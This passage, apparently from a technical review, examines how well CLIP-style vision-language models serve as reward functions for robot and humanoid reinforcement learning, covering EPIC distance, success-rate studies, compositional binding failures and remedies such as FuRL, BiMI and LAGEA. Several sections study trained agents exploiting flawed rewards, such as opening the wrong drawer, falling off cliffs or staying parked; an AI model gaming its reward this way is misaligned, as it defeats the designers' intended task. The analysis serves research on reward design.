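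Rocamonde and colleagues took their kneeling sample from the single training run in which the largest CLIP model gave the highest reward. They ran the policy saved at each checkpoint, collected all the images, and had one author label each as kneeling or not. The sample is fairly broad, ranging from an untrained humanoid to one that kneels well, but the frames all come from an agent trained to reach poses that the largest model scores highly. An agent trained on a smaller model would seek poses which that model overrates. If those poses never came up in the largest model's run, the distance measured for the smaller model doesn't reflect its worst mistakes.

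Rare mistakes also have little effect on a correlation. Suppose that in the 20% example, one frame in a thousand shows a strange pose that is not kneeling and scores 0.40. The distance rises only from 0.447 to 0.457. But an agent that can reach and hold this pose will prefer it to kneeling, because it earns 0.40 a step instead of 0.28. This example contradicts the claim by Rocamonde and colleagues that, for yes-or-no goals, the quality of the best policy under the CLIP reward depends entirely on the correlation.

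To test EPIC, Gleave and colleagues built a reward with this flaw, which they call Mirage. In their maze, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way state, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with a sound reward that a network had learned from preferences, and trained agents on both. Agents trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19.

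| Reward | Distance, random agent's states | Distance, expert's states | Distance, mixture of both | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks like the better reward on states visited by either the random agent or the expert, but training on it gives poor results. The problem shows up only on the mixed agent's states, because that agent gets around the wall and then wanders. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend samples with broad coverage.

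They also prove a guarantee. The *regret* is the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward, and EPIC limits it:

$$\text{regret}\le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

K measures how well the sample covers the transitions made by the best policy for each reward. At every time step, a transition's frequency under either policy must be at most K times its frequency in the sample. If the best policy for the CLIP reward settles in a state that the sample lacks, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply.

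Even with ideal coverage, the limit on regret is loose. In the kneeling example, with K = 1 (its lowest possible value), the humanoid's discount of 0.95, and a root-mean-square reward of 0.447 over the sample, the regret is at most 64. But an agent that can earn at most 1 per step can't have a return above 20, so the limit adds no information. It would become informative at a correlation of about 0.96.

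In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticize EPIC's guarantee because it covers only the best policies, and real training often stops short of those. They show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret, as they define it, for arbitrary pairs of policies. Their own distances give both bounds, but using them requires knowing how actions change the state. They also note that a reward that does well on any fixed dataset can fail once an agent optimizes it, because optimization changes which states occur. This caution also applies to the precision and recall curves for VLM-SR, which come from fixed recordings.

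### Whether the score rises with progress

A reward can separate finished from unfinished states and still give no guidance in between. Zhang and colleagues designed a small benchmark for *Reward-Zero* to check for this problem before training. They took successful recordings of five simulated tasks: opening a drawer, walking to a target, pushing a cube, inserting a peg and stacking one cube on another. From each recording they extracted four frames, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The drawer task has two recordings, so there are six recordings in total, with 24 frames and 18 steps between consecutive frames. A step counts as correct if its reward exceeds 0.001.

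They compared the CLIP potential with the slower version, which captions each frame and compares the caption with the goal.

| Method | Steps correct (of 18) | Start to finish correct (of 6) | Episodes that rise throughout (of 6) | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with penalty for resembling the first frame | 13 | 6 | 2 | about 5 ms |
| Captions, model told the goal | 12 | 5 | 2 | about 2 s |
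| Captions, model not told the goal | 12 | 6 | 1 | about 2 s |
| Captions, only visibly completed actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 2 s |

CLIP was right on 72% of the steps and the best captioning methods on 67%, a difference of one step. The evidence that CLIP is faster, by about 400 times, is much stronger. The last captioning method failed because its prompt included "No actions completed" as a fallback, and the model gave that answer for every frame. The other two reported progress that hadn't happened, such as describing a peg as partly inserted while it lay on the table.

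Eighteen steps is a small sample. If the steps were independent, random guessing would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, and the data would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 88%. The penalty for resembling the first frame also makes the six steps that begin at 0% easier, as well as all six comparisons of start with finish, whether or not CLIP recognises the goal. The first frame receives the full penalty, and almost any visible change reduces it. If the penalty was enough to get all six of those steps right, CLIP was right on only 7 of the other 12. The results table has no row for the goal sentence alone, which would show how much the penalty contributed.

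The benchmark also contains only successes, so a score that rose with any lasting change in the scene would do well on it.

Zhang and colleagues found that scores rose most clearly when the image changed a lot, as when a drawer opens or the robot walks across the scene. They describe the scores for these tasks as reliably rising, but the tasks make up three of the six episodes, and scores rose throughout in only two episodes. Small objects gave weaker signals. The peg is about 7 pixels wide in the image that CLIP receives. Their encoder, ViT-B/32, divides the image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole peg can fit inside one square.

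A larger test gave a much worse result for a newer encoder. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, used the base version of SigLIP2, an image-and-text model of the same general kind as CLIP, on three Metaworld tasks. They measured ranking and progress separately. For ranking, they collected 10,000 pairs of moments per task from random and mediocre attempts, and checked whether the moment with the higher true reward also had the higher similarity to the goal sentence. For progress, they took 50 expert recordings per task and computed the correlation between the order of the scores and the order of the frames. The results for the unmodified encoder, with scores averaged over three cameras, were:

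| Task | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 40.5% | −56% |
| Opening a drawer | 42.1% | −29% |
| Opening a door | 57.3% | 12% |

Averaged over tasks and camera views, SigLIP2 ranked 46.85% of the pairs correctly, slightly below chance, and its correlation with progress was −18%. The correlation varied greatly with the camera view. On the button task, it was −73% from one viewpoint and −12% from another. An agent trained on scores from the first viewpoint would mostly lose reward by approaching the button. Perhaps the arm hides the button as it gets closer, though Roy and colleagues don't test this.

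Their results also show that a model can rank attempts well without its score rising as the task progresses. They fine-tuned the encoder on recordings of other Metaworld tasks with several training losses. With the loss that did best overall, the encoder ranked 65% of the door-opening pairs correctly, but its score had only a 7% correlation with progress on expert recordings of that task. Opening the door requires the arm to reach the handle and then pull, and a score can distinguish bad attempts from better ones without following both stages in order.

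### Eight tasks for the humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid on eight tasks with plain cosine similarity as the reward. They used the first goal prompt they tried for each task and chose the learning algorithm's settings based on preliminary experiments with kneeling.

| Task | Goal prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
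| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |

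The four other successes with a rate of 100% are stronger evidence than kneeling, because the researchers had not tuned the algorithm on them.

In "Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning", the researchers trained a humanoid on each task with four random seeds, took the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward and recorded 100 episodes. One researcher watched them and estimated how many of each episode's 100 steps met a written criterion, choosing from 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. For the lotus position, both knees had to be on the floor and face outwards, with the feet facing inwards. For crossed arms, hands that merely touched did not count. An episode was a success if the humanoid met the criterion for at least 50% of the steps. However, the caption to the raw labels gives the threshold as more than 50 steps, so it is unclear whether an episode judged at exactly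 50 counted.

A success rate of 100% therefore describes one selected policy, not every training run. If each run had only an even chance of success, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of four would succeed, and selecting by CLIP reward would tend to pick a successful one whenever the goal pose scores highest. A designer who can do four runs may not mind, but someone who trains once could easily get a worse result. The 50% rule is also lenient, since a humanoid that kneels for 60 steps and then falls over still passes.

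The only rater was an author who knew what the method was meant to achieve. Rocamonde and colleagues call their protocol very basic and possibly biased. On their project page, they warn that numbers from human labels "might be misleading" and publish videos of every task so that readers can judge. Bias could plausibly have moved the 64% for hands on hips by some percentage points, but it is much less likely to have made a humanoid that fails to do the splits be rated successful in all 100 episodes.

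The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the humanoid may be physically unable to balance on one leg because its feet are round. If so, the 0% success rate is not evidence about CLIP, because even a perfect reward would have failed. For crossed arms and hands on hips, they attribute the failures to CLIP, because both poses look much like ordinary standing. A ranking test could show whether CLIP also contributes to the one-leg failure, without any training. Someone could pose the humanoid on one leg in the simulator, render the frames and check whether they score higher than frames of it standing on both legs.

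### Textures and camera

Before these experiments, Rocamonde and colleagues changed how the simulator draws the humanoid. They gave the robot and the background more realistic colours. They also replaced the standard camera, which moves with the robot, with a fixed one that looks slightly down at it. They then tested the changes on kneeling:

| Textures | Camera | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
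| Modified | Original | 91% |
| Modified | Modified | 100% |

Changing the textures raised success by 55 percentage points, and changing the camera raised it by another 9. The texture effect is large and agrees with the MountainCar result, but the camera effect is small enough that it could be variation between training runs. No experiment tested the new camera with the old textures, so the camera might matter more when the picture is otherwise poor.

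The camera's position matters for some other behaviours. Luo and colleagues trained humanoids with their video-based reward from each of four fixed viewpoints. Depending on the viewpoint, the average return out of 1,000 ranged from 568 to 875 for running and from 452 to 724 for the harder task of sitting, but only from 912 to 931 for standing. The best view for running was from 180 degrees. For sitting it was from the side, where the distance between robot and chair is easier to see. These averages come from a few runs that varied widely, but they suggest that a designer who describes a task in only a sentence still has to choose a camera for it, and needs some measure of success to choose well.

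### Four sizes of CLIP

The claim that larger models make better rewards is based on the kneeling task. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models by EPIC distance to the human labels and by the success rate of agents trained on each, with two seeds per model. The distance fell by roughly the same amount each time model size grew by the same factor. The success rate was 0% for RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, and 100% for ViT-bigG-14.

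A steady improvement in correlation can produce such a jump because training depends on which pose scores highest, while the correlation averages over all frames. Suppose that 20% of the sampled frames show kneeling, 10% a stable crouch and 70% other poses. Let all four models give the crouch 0.27 and the other poses 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.016 within each group, and let larger models give kneeling steadily higher scores (all figures invented):

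| Model | Mean score for kneeling | Mean score for the crouch | EPIC distance | Pose with the highest mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.245 | 0.27 | 0.63 | Crouch |
| Second | 0.255 | 0.27 | 0.56 | Crouch |
| Third | 0.265 | 0.27 | 0.49 | Crouch |
| Largest | 0.275 | 0.27 | 0.43 | Kneeling |

The distance falls by about 0.07 each time. An agent that can hold either pose crouches under the three smaller models and kneels under the largest, because the order of the two poses changes between 0.265 and 0.275. The first three distances are not enough to predict where that change occurs. Rocamonde and colleagues likewise observe that the distance improves predictably, but the point at which an agent learns the task is hard to predict.

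The success criterion could also exaggerate a jump. If the humanoid had knelt for 40 steps under one model and 60 under the next, the 50% rule would give success rates of 0% and 100%. That is unlikely here, because the raw labels also differ starkly between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14. The smaller models may also have failed because of the algorithm's settings. A model whose scores lie closer together may need a smaller bonus for varied actions in SAC, but the researchers used one set of settings throughout.

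With two seeds and one task, the results show only that the humanoid can learn to kneel from the largest model's reward and doesn't do so reliably from the smaller models' rewards with these settings. If ViT-H-14's true success rate were 30%, two runs would both fail about half the time. The six failures across the three smaller models are stronger evidence, but at a true success rate of 30% they would still occur about 12% of the time. Testing each policy over 100 episodes doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it measures how well that policy performs, not how often training produces a good one. RN50 differs from the other models in architecture and training data as well as size. The paper's introduction says that only the largest model could learn the humanoid tasks it illustrates, including the splits and the lotus position, but the paper compares model sizes only on kneeling.

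### Newer encoders and later tests

Later work has mostly used smaller encoders than the one that succeeded. The closest thing to a replication seems to be the HumanoidBench comparison by Luo and colleagues, which used ViT-H-14 to supplement a hand-written reward. The average return did not reach the benchmark's success threshold on any of their nine humanoid tasks, though standing came fairly close, at 729 against a threshold of 800. The original study reports 100% success for standing up, but it used a larger encoder, and its rater only judged whether the robot stood without falling, which is an easier standard to meet than this threshold.

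*VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as its CLIP baseline, with the plain cosine similarity at each step as the reward. A model of nearly the same design had a 0% success rate at kneeling. A new method that beats such a baseline has beaten a version of VLM-RM that its inventors would have expected to fail on a hard task.

Luo and colleagues also compared two sizes of ViCLIP, the video encoder in their method, with 428 million and 150 million parameters. The larger one scored higher on running (749 against 517) and on the harder sitting task (757 against 690), but lower on crossing slopes (735 against 779). Both scored 918 on standing. They took these results as confirmation that larger models do better, but the evidence is weak because the smaller encoder's score for running had a standard deviation of 383 over three runs.

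*Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety* (2026) compares encoders of different generations. It trains a multimodal model to find hazards in pictures, and part of the reward is the similarity between an image region and a text. The method worked with CLIP and SigLIP, and the newer EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2 brought moderate further gains. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same input and uses only the differences in their rewards, which makes it fairly tolerant of noisy scores. A reward model has far more chances to make errors when a humanoid must hold a pose for 100 steps. SigLIP2 also ranked Metaworld states no better than chance, so a newer encoder alone does not guarantee a better reward for controlling a robot.

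## What the score gets wrong, and what training does with the errors

Suppose a robot arm has to put a red block on a blue one, but puts the blue block on the red one. The two outcomes differ only in the order of the blocks, and their captions use the same words. If CLIP scores the two pictures almost equally, the reward will do little to teach the agent the right order. If CLIP scores the wrong picture higher, training will favour the mistake, even if it scores other pictures accurately.

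### One change at a time

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, built a benchmark from pairs of this kind. They used an image generator to create 80 realistic scenes with several objects each, and about 22 edited versions of every scene. Each edit changes one thing in the picture and the matching phrase in the caption. On average it alters 8% of the pixels, while the paired images in earlier benchmarks differ in 97%. The edits cover many of the distinctions that a robot's reward depends on (the robot examples are invented):

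| What the edit changes | Pairs | A similar pair in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 104 | Humanoid with its arms crossed, or hanging |
| State | 146 | Drawer open, or closed |
| Spatial relation | 99 | Cup in a bowl, or beside it |
| Colours exchanged between two objects | 104 | Red block on a blue one, or blue on red |
| Number | 100 | Two pegs in the board, or three |
| Presence | 104 | Lid on the pot, or no lid |

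A model passes a pair if both correct combinations of image and caption score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass one time in six, because 4 of the 24 orderings put the two correct combinations on top. Delisle and Perona tested 22 models with separate image and text encoders, as in CLIP. All of them scored at or below chance on the benchmark as a whole, although they do well on earlier benchmarks.

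This test is stricter than a reward requires, since a reward only compares images against one sentence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the prompt "arms crossed" scores 0.262 for an image of crossed arms and 0.260 for one of hanging arms, while "arms hanging" scores them 0.255 and 0.251. The encoder fails the test because the image of crossed arms scores higher under both prompts. A designer who wants crossed arms would still get the correct ranking, but only by luck, and the margin of 0.002 could easily disappear when the humanoid turns slightly.

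Rewording the prompt can't always widen that margin. If **g** is the embedding of the prompt and **s**₁ and **s**₂ are those of the two frames, all of length one, then

$$|\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}_1-\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{s}_2|\;\le\;\lVert\mathbf{s}_1-\mathbf{s}_2\rVert$$

When the image encoder maps two poses to nearly the same point, they get nearly the same reward whatever the prompt. This may have happened with the humanoid's crossed arms and hands on hips.

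### Which colour belongs to which block

Assigning the right colour to the right block is an example of *binding*. *Winoground*, an earlier benchmark, tests binding with pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. CLIP-type models score only slightly above chance on the benchmark, according to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025). The paper also cites studies that found failures with spatial relations, negation and counting.

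Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, traces the weakness to CLIP's training loss. Most false captions in a batch describe unrelated things, so an encoder that recognises the words but ignores how they combine can reject them just as well as one that binds correctly. Binding lowers the loss only when a false caption contains the same words in a different arrangement. Let π be the share of false captions that are deliberate swaps of this kind, and π_impl the share that match by accident. For a loss with one false caption per image, Lo proves that an encoder which ignores binding loses at most

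$$(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny when unrelated captions are easy to reject. If one false caption in a million were a swap, ignoring binding would cost at most 0.0000007, whereas random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Even an encoder that reversed every binding would lose very little. CLIP's real batches contain 32,767 false captions per image, which makes an accidental swap more likely, but few web captions are exact rearrangements of one another.

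Lo also measured the text encoders of 18 published models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. The distance between the embeddings of two captions with swapped colours limits how much higher any image can score with one caption than with the other. Lo compared this distance with the largest possible when both captions stay equally close to a neutral list of the same words. The measured distances were only 25% to 35% of that maximum, so the models could separate the captions much further without pushing paraphrases apart. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on swapped captions, had the highest percentage.

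Newer encoders do not reliably fix these errors. *Auto-Comp* (2026) found that SigLIP-type models consistently beat those trained with CLIP's loss. Placing the objects in a full scene instead of on a white background improved results on swapped descriptions by up to 17.4 percentage points, but nearly always made colour binding worse. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared accuracy on the parts of a description with accuracy on their combination. In one of its tests, OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, scored 41.3% on the parts and 28.8% on the combination, while the newer SigLIP 2 scored 33.7% and 18.9%. On more complex descriptions, SigLIP 2 scored only 12.7% on the combination.

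Fine-tuning with the method in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) improved CLIP by 21.9% on a test of word order and 14.4% on relations, but by only 5.8% on attributes such as colour.

### Negation, hidden objects and drawn scenes

A prompt such as "a table with no cup on it" still contains the word "cup", so CLIP may give a high score to a picture with a cup. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP, a model trained on videos and text, on expert play in three games, then tested both on negation and other changes. Starting with episodes that matched their instructions, they put "do not" in front of the instruction, played the episode backwards, or joined two tasks and then swapped their order or removed one in only the episode or only the text. The altered pairs still received high scores, even though they no longer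 matched.

The last of these tests matters most for a reward. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, an agent that only picks up the tool can earn much of the reward. Negation is easier to avoid because a designer can often describe the desired state directly, as in "an empty table".

Occlusion is a different problem, because the image may not contain the information needed. If the robot's arm hides the hole, the image may be identical whether the peg is inside or just in front of it, and no encoder can tell the two apart. Another camera might help, but a larger CLIP model would not. Unrealistic rendering lies between these cases, because the information is in the picture but in a form CLIP rarely saw in training. Realistic textures fixed the problem in both MountainCar and the kneeling humanoid task. In Minigrid, Huang and colleagues found many cases where the model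 failed to reward the agent when it reached its goal, and they blame the abstract shapes.

Much larger models that answer in words also misjudge position. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a robot 5 out of 5 although the last frame showed a toy monkey held above the towel it was supposed to lie on.

### Why training makes rare errors common

A scoring error that is rare in a fixed dataset can become common in training. A humanoid run covers 10 million frames, so a pose that appears in one frame out of 100,000 will come up about 100 times. If CLIP wrongly gives that pose a high score, the algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely.

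Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, give a rule for which errors will grow. They consider training that maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under this objective gives an episode τ with reward r(τ) the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, training makes an outcome more frequent if and only if its average reward is above the average over all the starting policy's episodes. A mistake can therefore become more frequent even if it scores lower than a success, as long as it scores higher than the failures it replaces.

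They tested this on a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of three. The reward came from Robometer, the fine-tuned model that had avoided false successes in its own developers' tests. The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of episodes and the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer episodes 0.61, while the average over all episodes was 0.32, which means that the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. Putting these averages into the formula, and ignoring the variation within each group, gives:

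| Strength of training, 1/β | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

The measured changes were similar to those at a strength of 2. Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measure of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. The difference persisted on a physical robot, where policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true success.

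Testing Robometer on recorded episodes would not have revealed this problem, because most failures are episodes in which the robot achieves little, and those are easy to recognise. A randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure is a wrong-drawer episode, the success scores higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo, Xu and colleagues also trained agents on a reward closer to CLIP's. LIV, an encoder designed for robot control, scored the last frame by its similarity to the text. They used a more restricted form of training for these runs and for a further set with Robometer. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the 20 runs, including some with each reward. Strong enough training can also reduce success, because only the very highest scores then matter and wrong-object episodes may have them.

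To apply the rule before training, a designer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and checks whether any kind of failure scores above the episodes it could replace. This test's predictions were correct in all nine cases the researchers tried, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a near-red one stood beside it. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one particular position, regardless of which cube it was. When the near-red cube stood there, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. Training eliminated wrong stacks in the other two arrangements.

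In a simulator, the designer can also repair the reward without labels. After each episode, the program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, renders the frames again and scores those. An episode in which the robot opened the wrong drawer then looks as if nothing had moved. With this reward, success in the difficult stacking arrangement rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks. The researchers also tried a simpler repair, subtracting each episode's score against the wrong instruction from its original score, but wrong-drawer episodes still ranked above successes. Adding a description of the mistake therefore doesn't help if the model can't tell which drawer it refers to.

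### Rewards that are worse than none

Huang and colleagues compared how much false positives and false negatives hurt performance in an artificial test where they controlled the errors. One version of the reward omitted a fraction of the true subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off bonus of 0.1 at wrong locations covering the same fraction of the map. The false bonuses hurt performance more. But the comparison is uneven, because a map has far more locations than subgoals, so the agent met many more false bonuses than missing rewards.

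Their theoretical argument treats the similarity reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its final goal. An existing theorem limits how much an agent can lose by relying on such an estimate, as long as the estimate is never too high. False negatives don't affect this guarantee, but a single false positive can break it. The agent could then lose more than the theorem's limit, though this doesn't prove that learning will suffer.

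The training results are more direct evidence. All the agents received a sparse true reward, and most also received an extra reward. The novelty bonus in the table comes from DEIR, which rewards the agent for seeing new things and uses no language. The similarity reward comes from the model that uses the current frame.

| Added to the true reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
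| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the plain similarity reward was worse than no added reward at all. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents even collected it for falling off cliffs. BiMI is the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose. It starts from their one-time reward for passing a threshold, and reduces that reward if the instruction passes too often:

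$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{similarity}\ge\hat q\,]-p(l),\;0\big)$$

Here q̂ is the threshold and p(l) is the share of recent steps on which instruction l passed it. An instruction that passes on 40% of steps therefore earns only 0.6. Cliff falls earned very little under this rule. Combining BiMI with the novelty bonus gave the best results, but clearly beat the novelty bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, agents did worse with any similarity-based reward than without one. The researchers acknowledge that their long tasks with very sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm of false positives.

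A result from Gumbsch and colleagues also supports accepting some false negatives. In a task where a robot moves a can, their judge accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips when given the original instruction. With a rewritten instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips from the same demonstrations but missed 31.2% of the successes, and the policy trained with the rewritten instruction did better. But if a reward consistently misses one kind of success, training can make that kind disappear. For example, a humanoid can kneel correctly while sitting back on its heels, but by the rule from *CriticHack*, training will make this pose rarer if CLIP gives it a below-average score.

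### Getting an agent unstuck

An inaccurate reward can also stop an agent from ever reaching the goal. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, call rewards from pretrained models "fuzzy" because they capture roughly what a task is about but get the details wrong. In one of their Metaworld examples, an arm that had to open a door moved to where the gripper should be once the door was open, without touching the handle, and stayed there. The image probably looked enough like success that any move back towards the handle would have lowered the reward.

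FuRL adds the similarity, with a small weight of 0.05, to a true reward of 1 for success, and tries to correct the similarity during training. The encoder stays fixed, but its image and text embeddings each pass through a small trainable network. Whenever a frame o_n from a failed attempt scores too close to a frame o_p from a successful one, or above it, these networks incur the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;r(o_n)-r(o_p)+\delta\big)$$

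where δ is the required margin. A second term ranks later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones. Before the first success there is nothing to compare against, so FuRL ranks failed attempts by their similarity to an image of the goal.

To find that first success, FuRL uses a second agent that learns from the true reward alone. The two agents take turns controlling the arm within an episode. If the agent that follows the similarity gets stuck, the other can move the arm somewhere new, and both learn from the shared experience. Fu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on ten Metaworld tasks, with five runs each:

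| Reward and method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Similarity only (VLM-RM) | 0% |
| True reward only | 37% |
| True reward and unmodified similarity | 28% |
| The same, with a second agent taking turns | 54% |
| The same, with corrected similarity | 70% |
| The same, with a goal image (full FuRL) | 76% |

The second agent contributed the largest gain, 26 points, and the correction added another 16. With the default encoder, LIV, adding the unmodified similarity to the true reward did worse than using the true reward alone. With CLIP, the two were about equal (38% and 37%), and FuRL reached 70%. VLM-RM probably also used LIV. If so, its 0% is not a fair test of the original method, whose humanoid results depended on a very large CLIP model. No method succeeded at inserting a peg or at picking up an object and placing it at its target. FuRL also needs a detector for true success, which a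 goal sentence was supposed to replace.

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) extend FuRL in *LAGEA* because they think early reward errors can still compound on long tasks. After each episode, a small vision-language model writes a structured account of what went wrong. LAGEA turns this account into an embedding and rewards the agent for moving towards both the goal and the account's advice. It rewards changes in similarity rather than similarity itself, so an arm that stops in a high-scoring position earns essentially nothing more. It applies this reward only to failures and reduces it as the agent improves.

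Chowdhury and colleagues report average success 5.3% higher than the best earlier methods on Metaworld with fixed goals, and 9.0% higher with random goals. Their formula limits each change to a range from −1 to 1, which may leave a loophole. An agent could approach the goal in many small steps, retreat in one large step that loses less reward than the approach gained, and then repeat the cycle.

### Whether larger models are enough

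Rocamonde and colleagues link all their failures to known weaknesses of current models, except the failure to balance on one leg, which may have a physical cause. They expect larger models to overcome most of these weaknesses, because reward quality on the kneeling task improved steadily with model size. Fu and colleagues think a larger model can make the reward less fuzzy but is unlikely to make it exact, because the model has never been trained on the task.

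Binding is a more specific reason to doubt that a larger encoder is enough. If Lo is right about the loss, a larger encoder trained on the same kind of captions gains as little from learning binding as a smaller one does. Training on more swapped captions would change that incentive. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that no embedding space of CLIP's kind can be ideal, even in a simplified world. But Lo formulates the requirements differently and proves that suitable embeddings exist and need few dimensions.

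Lo does find a limit for nested descriptions, such as "the block on the box beside the cup", when an encoder builds a description's embedding by adding up its parts level by level. With two parts at each level, the effect of swapping two of the innermost parts halves with every further level, and distinguishing one more level takes four times as many dimensions. In simulations with 512 dimensions, at most two levels could be told apart. Real text encoders don't have to work this way, so the limit may not apply to them.

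Even perfect perception would leave the goal underspecified. "Robot closing green drawer" leaves open whether the robot may slam the drawer or knock over a cup on the way, so a model that interpreted the sentence perfectly could give full reward in all these cases. A larger model might fill some gaps with what people usually mean, but it has no way to determine what this particular designer wants. The reward can also depend on how the goal is worded. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can make vision-language reward models give contradictory rewards for the same episode.

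Rocamonde and colleagues accept this objection. They write that the reward will be wrong if the text omits something the designer intends, and that this risk grows with the task's complexity. For complex tasks, they suggest giving the goal in several steps, perhaps through a dialogue with the model. They also consider it crucial to monitor trained agents independently of the automated reward. Such monitoring has to record more than the success rate. In the drawer experiment, success rose from 17% to 27%, which on its own would have suggested that training was working, but the share of episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%.

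## Why one fixed sentence fails as a goal

"A humanoid robot kneeling" works as a goal prompt because one frame can show a kneel, the humanoid isn't kneeling when the episode starts, most correct kneels look alike, and nothing else in the scene changes what counts as kneeling. Driving has none of these properties. Researchers have still trained simulated cars on CLIP rewards, and their results show what a static language goal (a prompt fixed before training) leaves out.

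### Four kinds of goal that a sentence misses

A single frame shows only one instant of a movement such as walking, which is probably why a frame score ruined running in the HumanoidBench comparison. Similarly, a picture of a car in its lane looks much the same at 0 km/h and at 30 km/h, so "a car is driving safely" fits both.

Avoiding collisions is a condition the agent has to maintain throughout the episode. A parked car satisfies "no collisions occur" in every frame, and starting to drive can only risk a collision. Under VLM-SR's rule, the first frame would earn the reward and end the episode. A more accurate CLIP model wouldn't help, because the parked car does meet the goal.

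*VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a reward that uses no language. One of its comparison rewards for agents in CARLA, a driving simulator, was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which the simulator computes without error. After a million steps, the agent trained on this reward with SAC averaged 0.01 km/h and covered 21 centimetres per episode.

"Drive safely" is an abstract goal that many different states satisfy. Waiting at a junction, passing a cyclist with plenty of room and cruising on an empty road are all safe, but CLIP gives the sentence a single embedding, and some of these scenes will lie closer to it than others. If the empty road scored 0.27 and the junction 0.23 (invented figures), the agent would get less reward for waiting properly at the junction than for cruising on the empty road. Huang and colleagues contrast this goal with "Put carrot in bowl",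 which has far fewer acceptable outcomes.

The right goal can change with the scene. In one *VLM-RL* recording, a trained car approaches a stationary vehicle at about 25 km/h, stops behind it, and drives on when the other vehicle leaves. "A car stopped behind another car" would be a good goal only for the middle of that recording.

### LORD rewards distance from an accident

An accident is easier to describe than good driving. Ye, Tao and colleagues based a method called LORD on this idea in 2024. The designer describes an undesired state, and the agent earns more the less its view resembles the description. As Huang and colleagues give it, the reward is

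$$R_{\text{LORD}}(s)=1-\cos\big(f_I(o),f_T(l_{\text{neg}})\big)$$

where f_I and f_T are CLIP's image and text encoders, o is the image and l_neg is the description, for example "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The prompt is concrete, and it avoids the negation that CLIP handles badly. But a parked car still earns nearly the full reward at every step.

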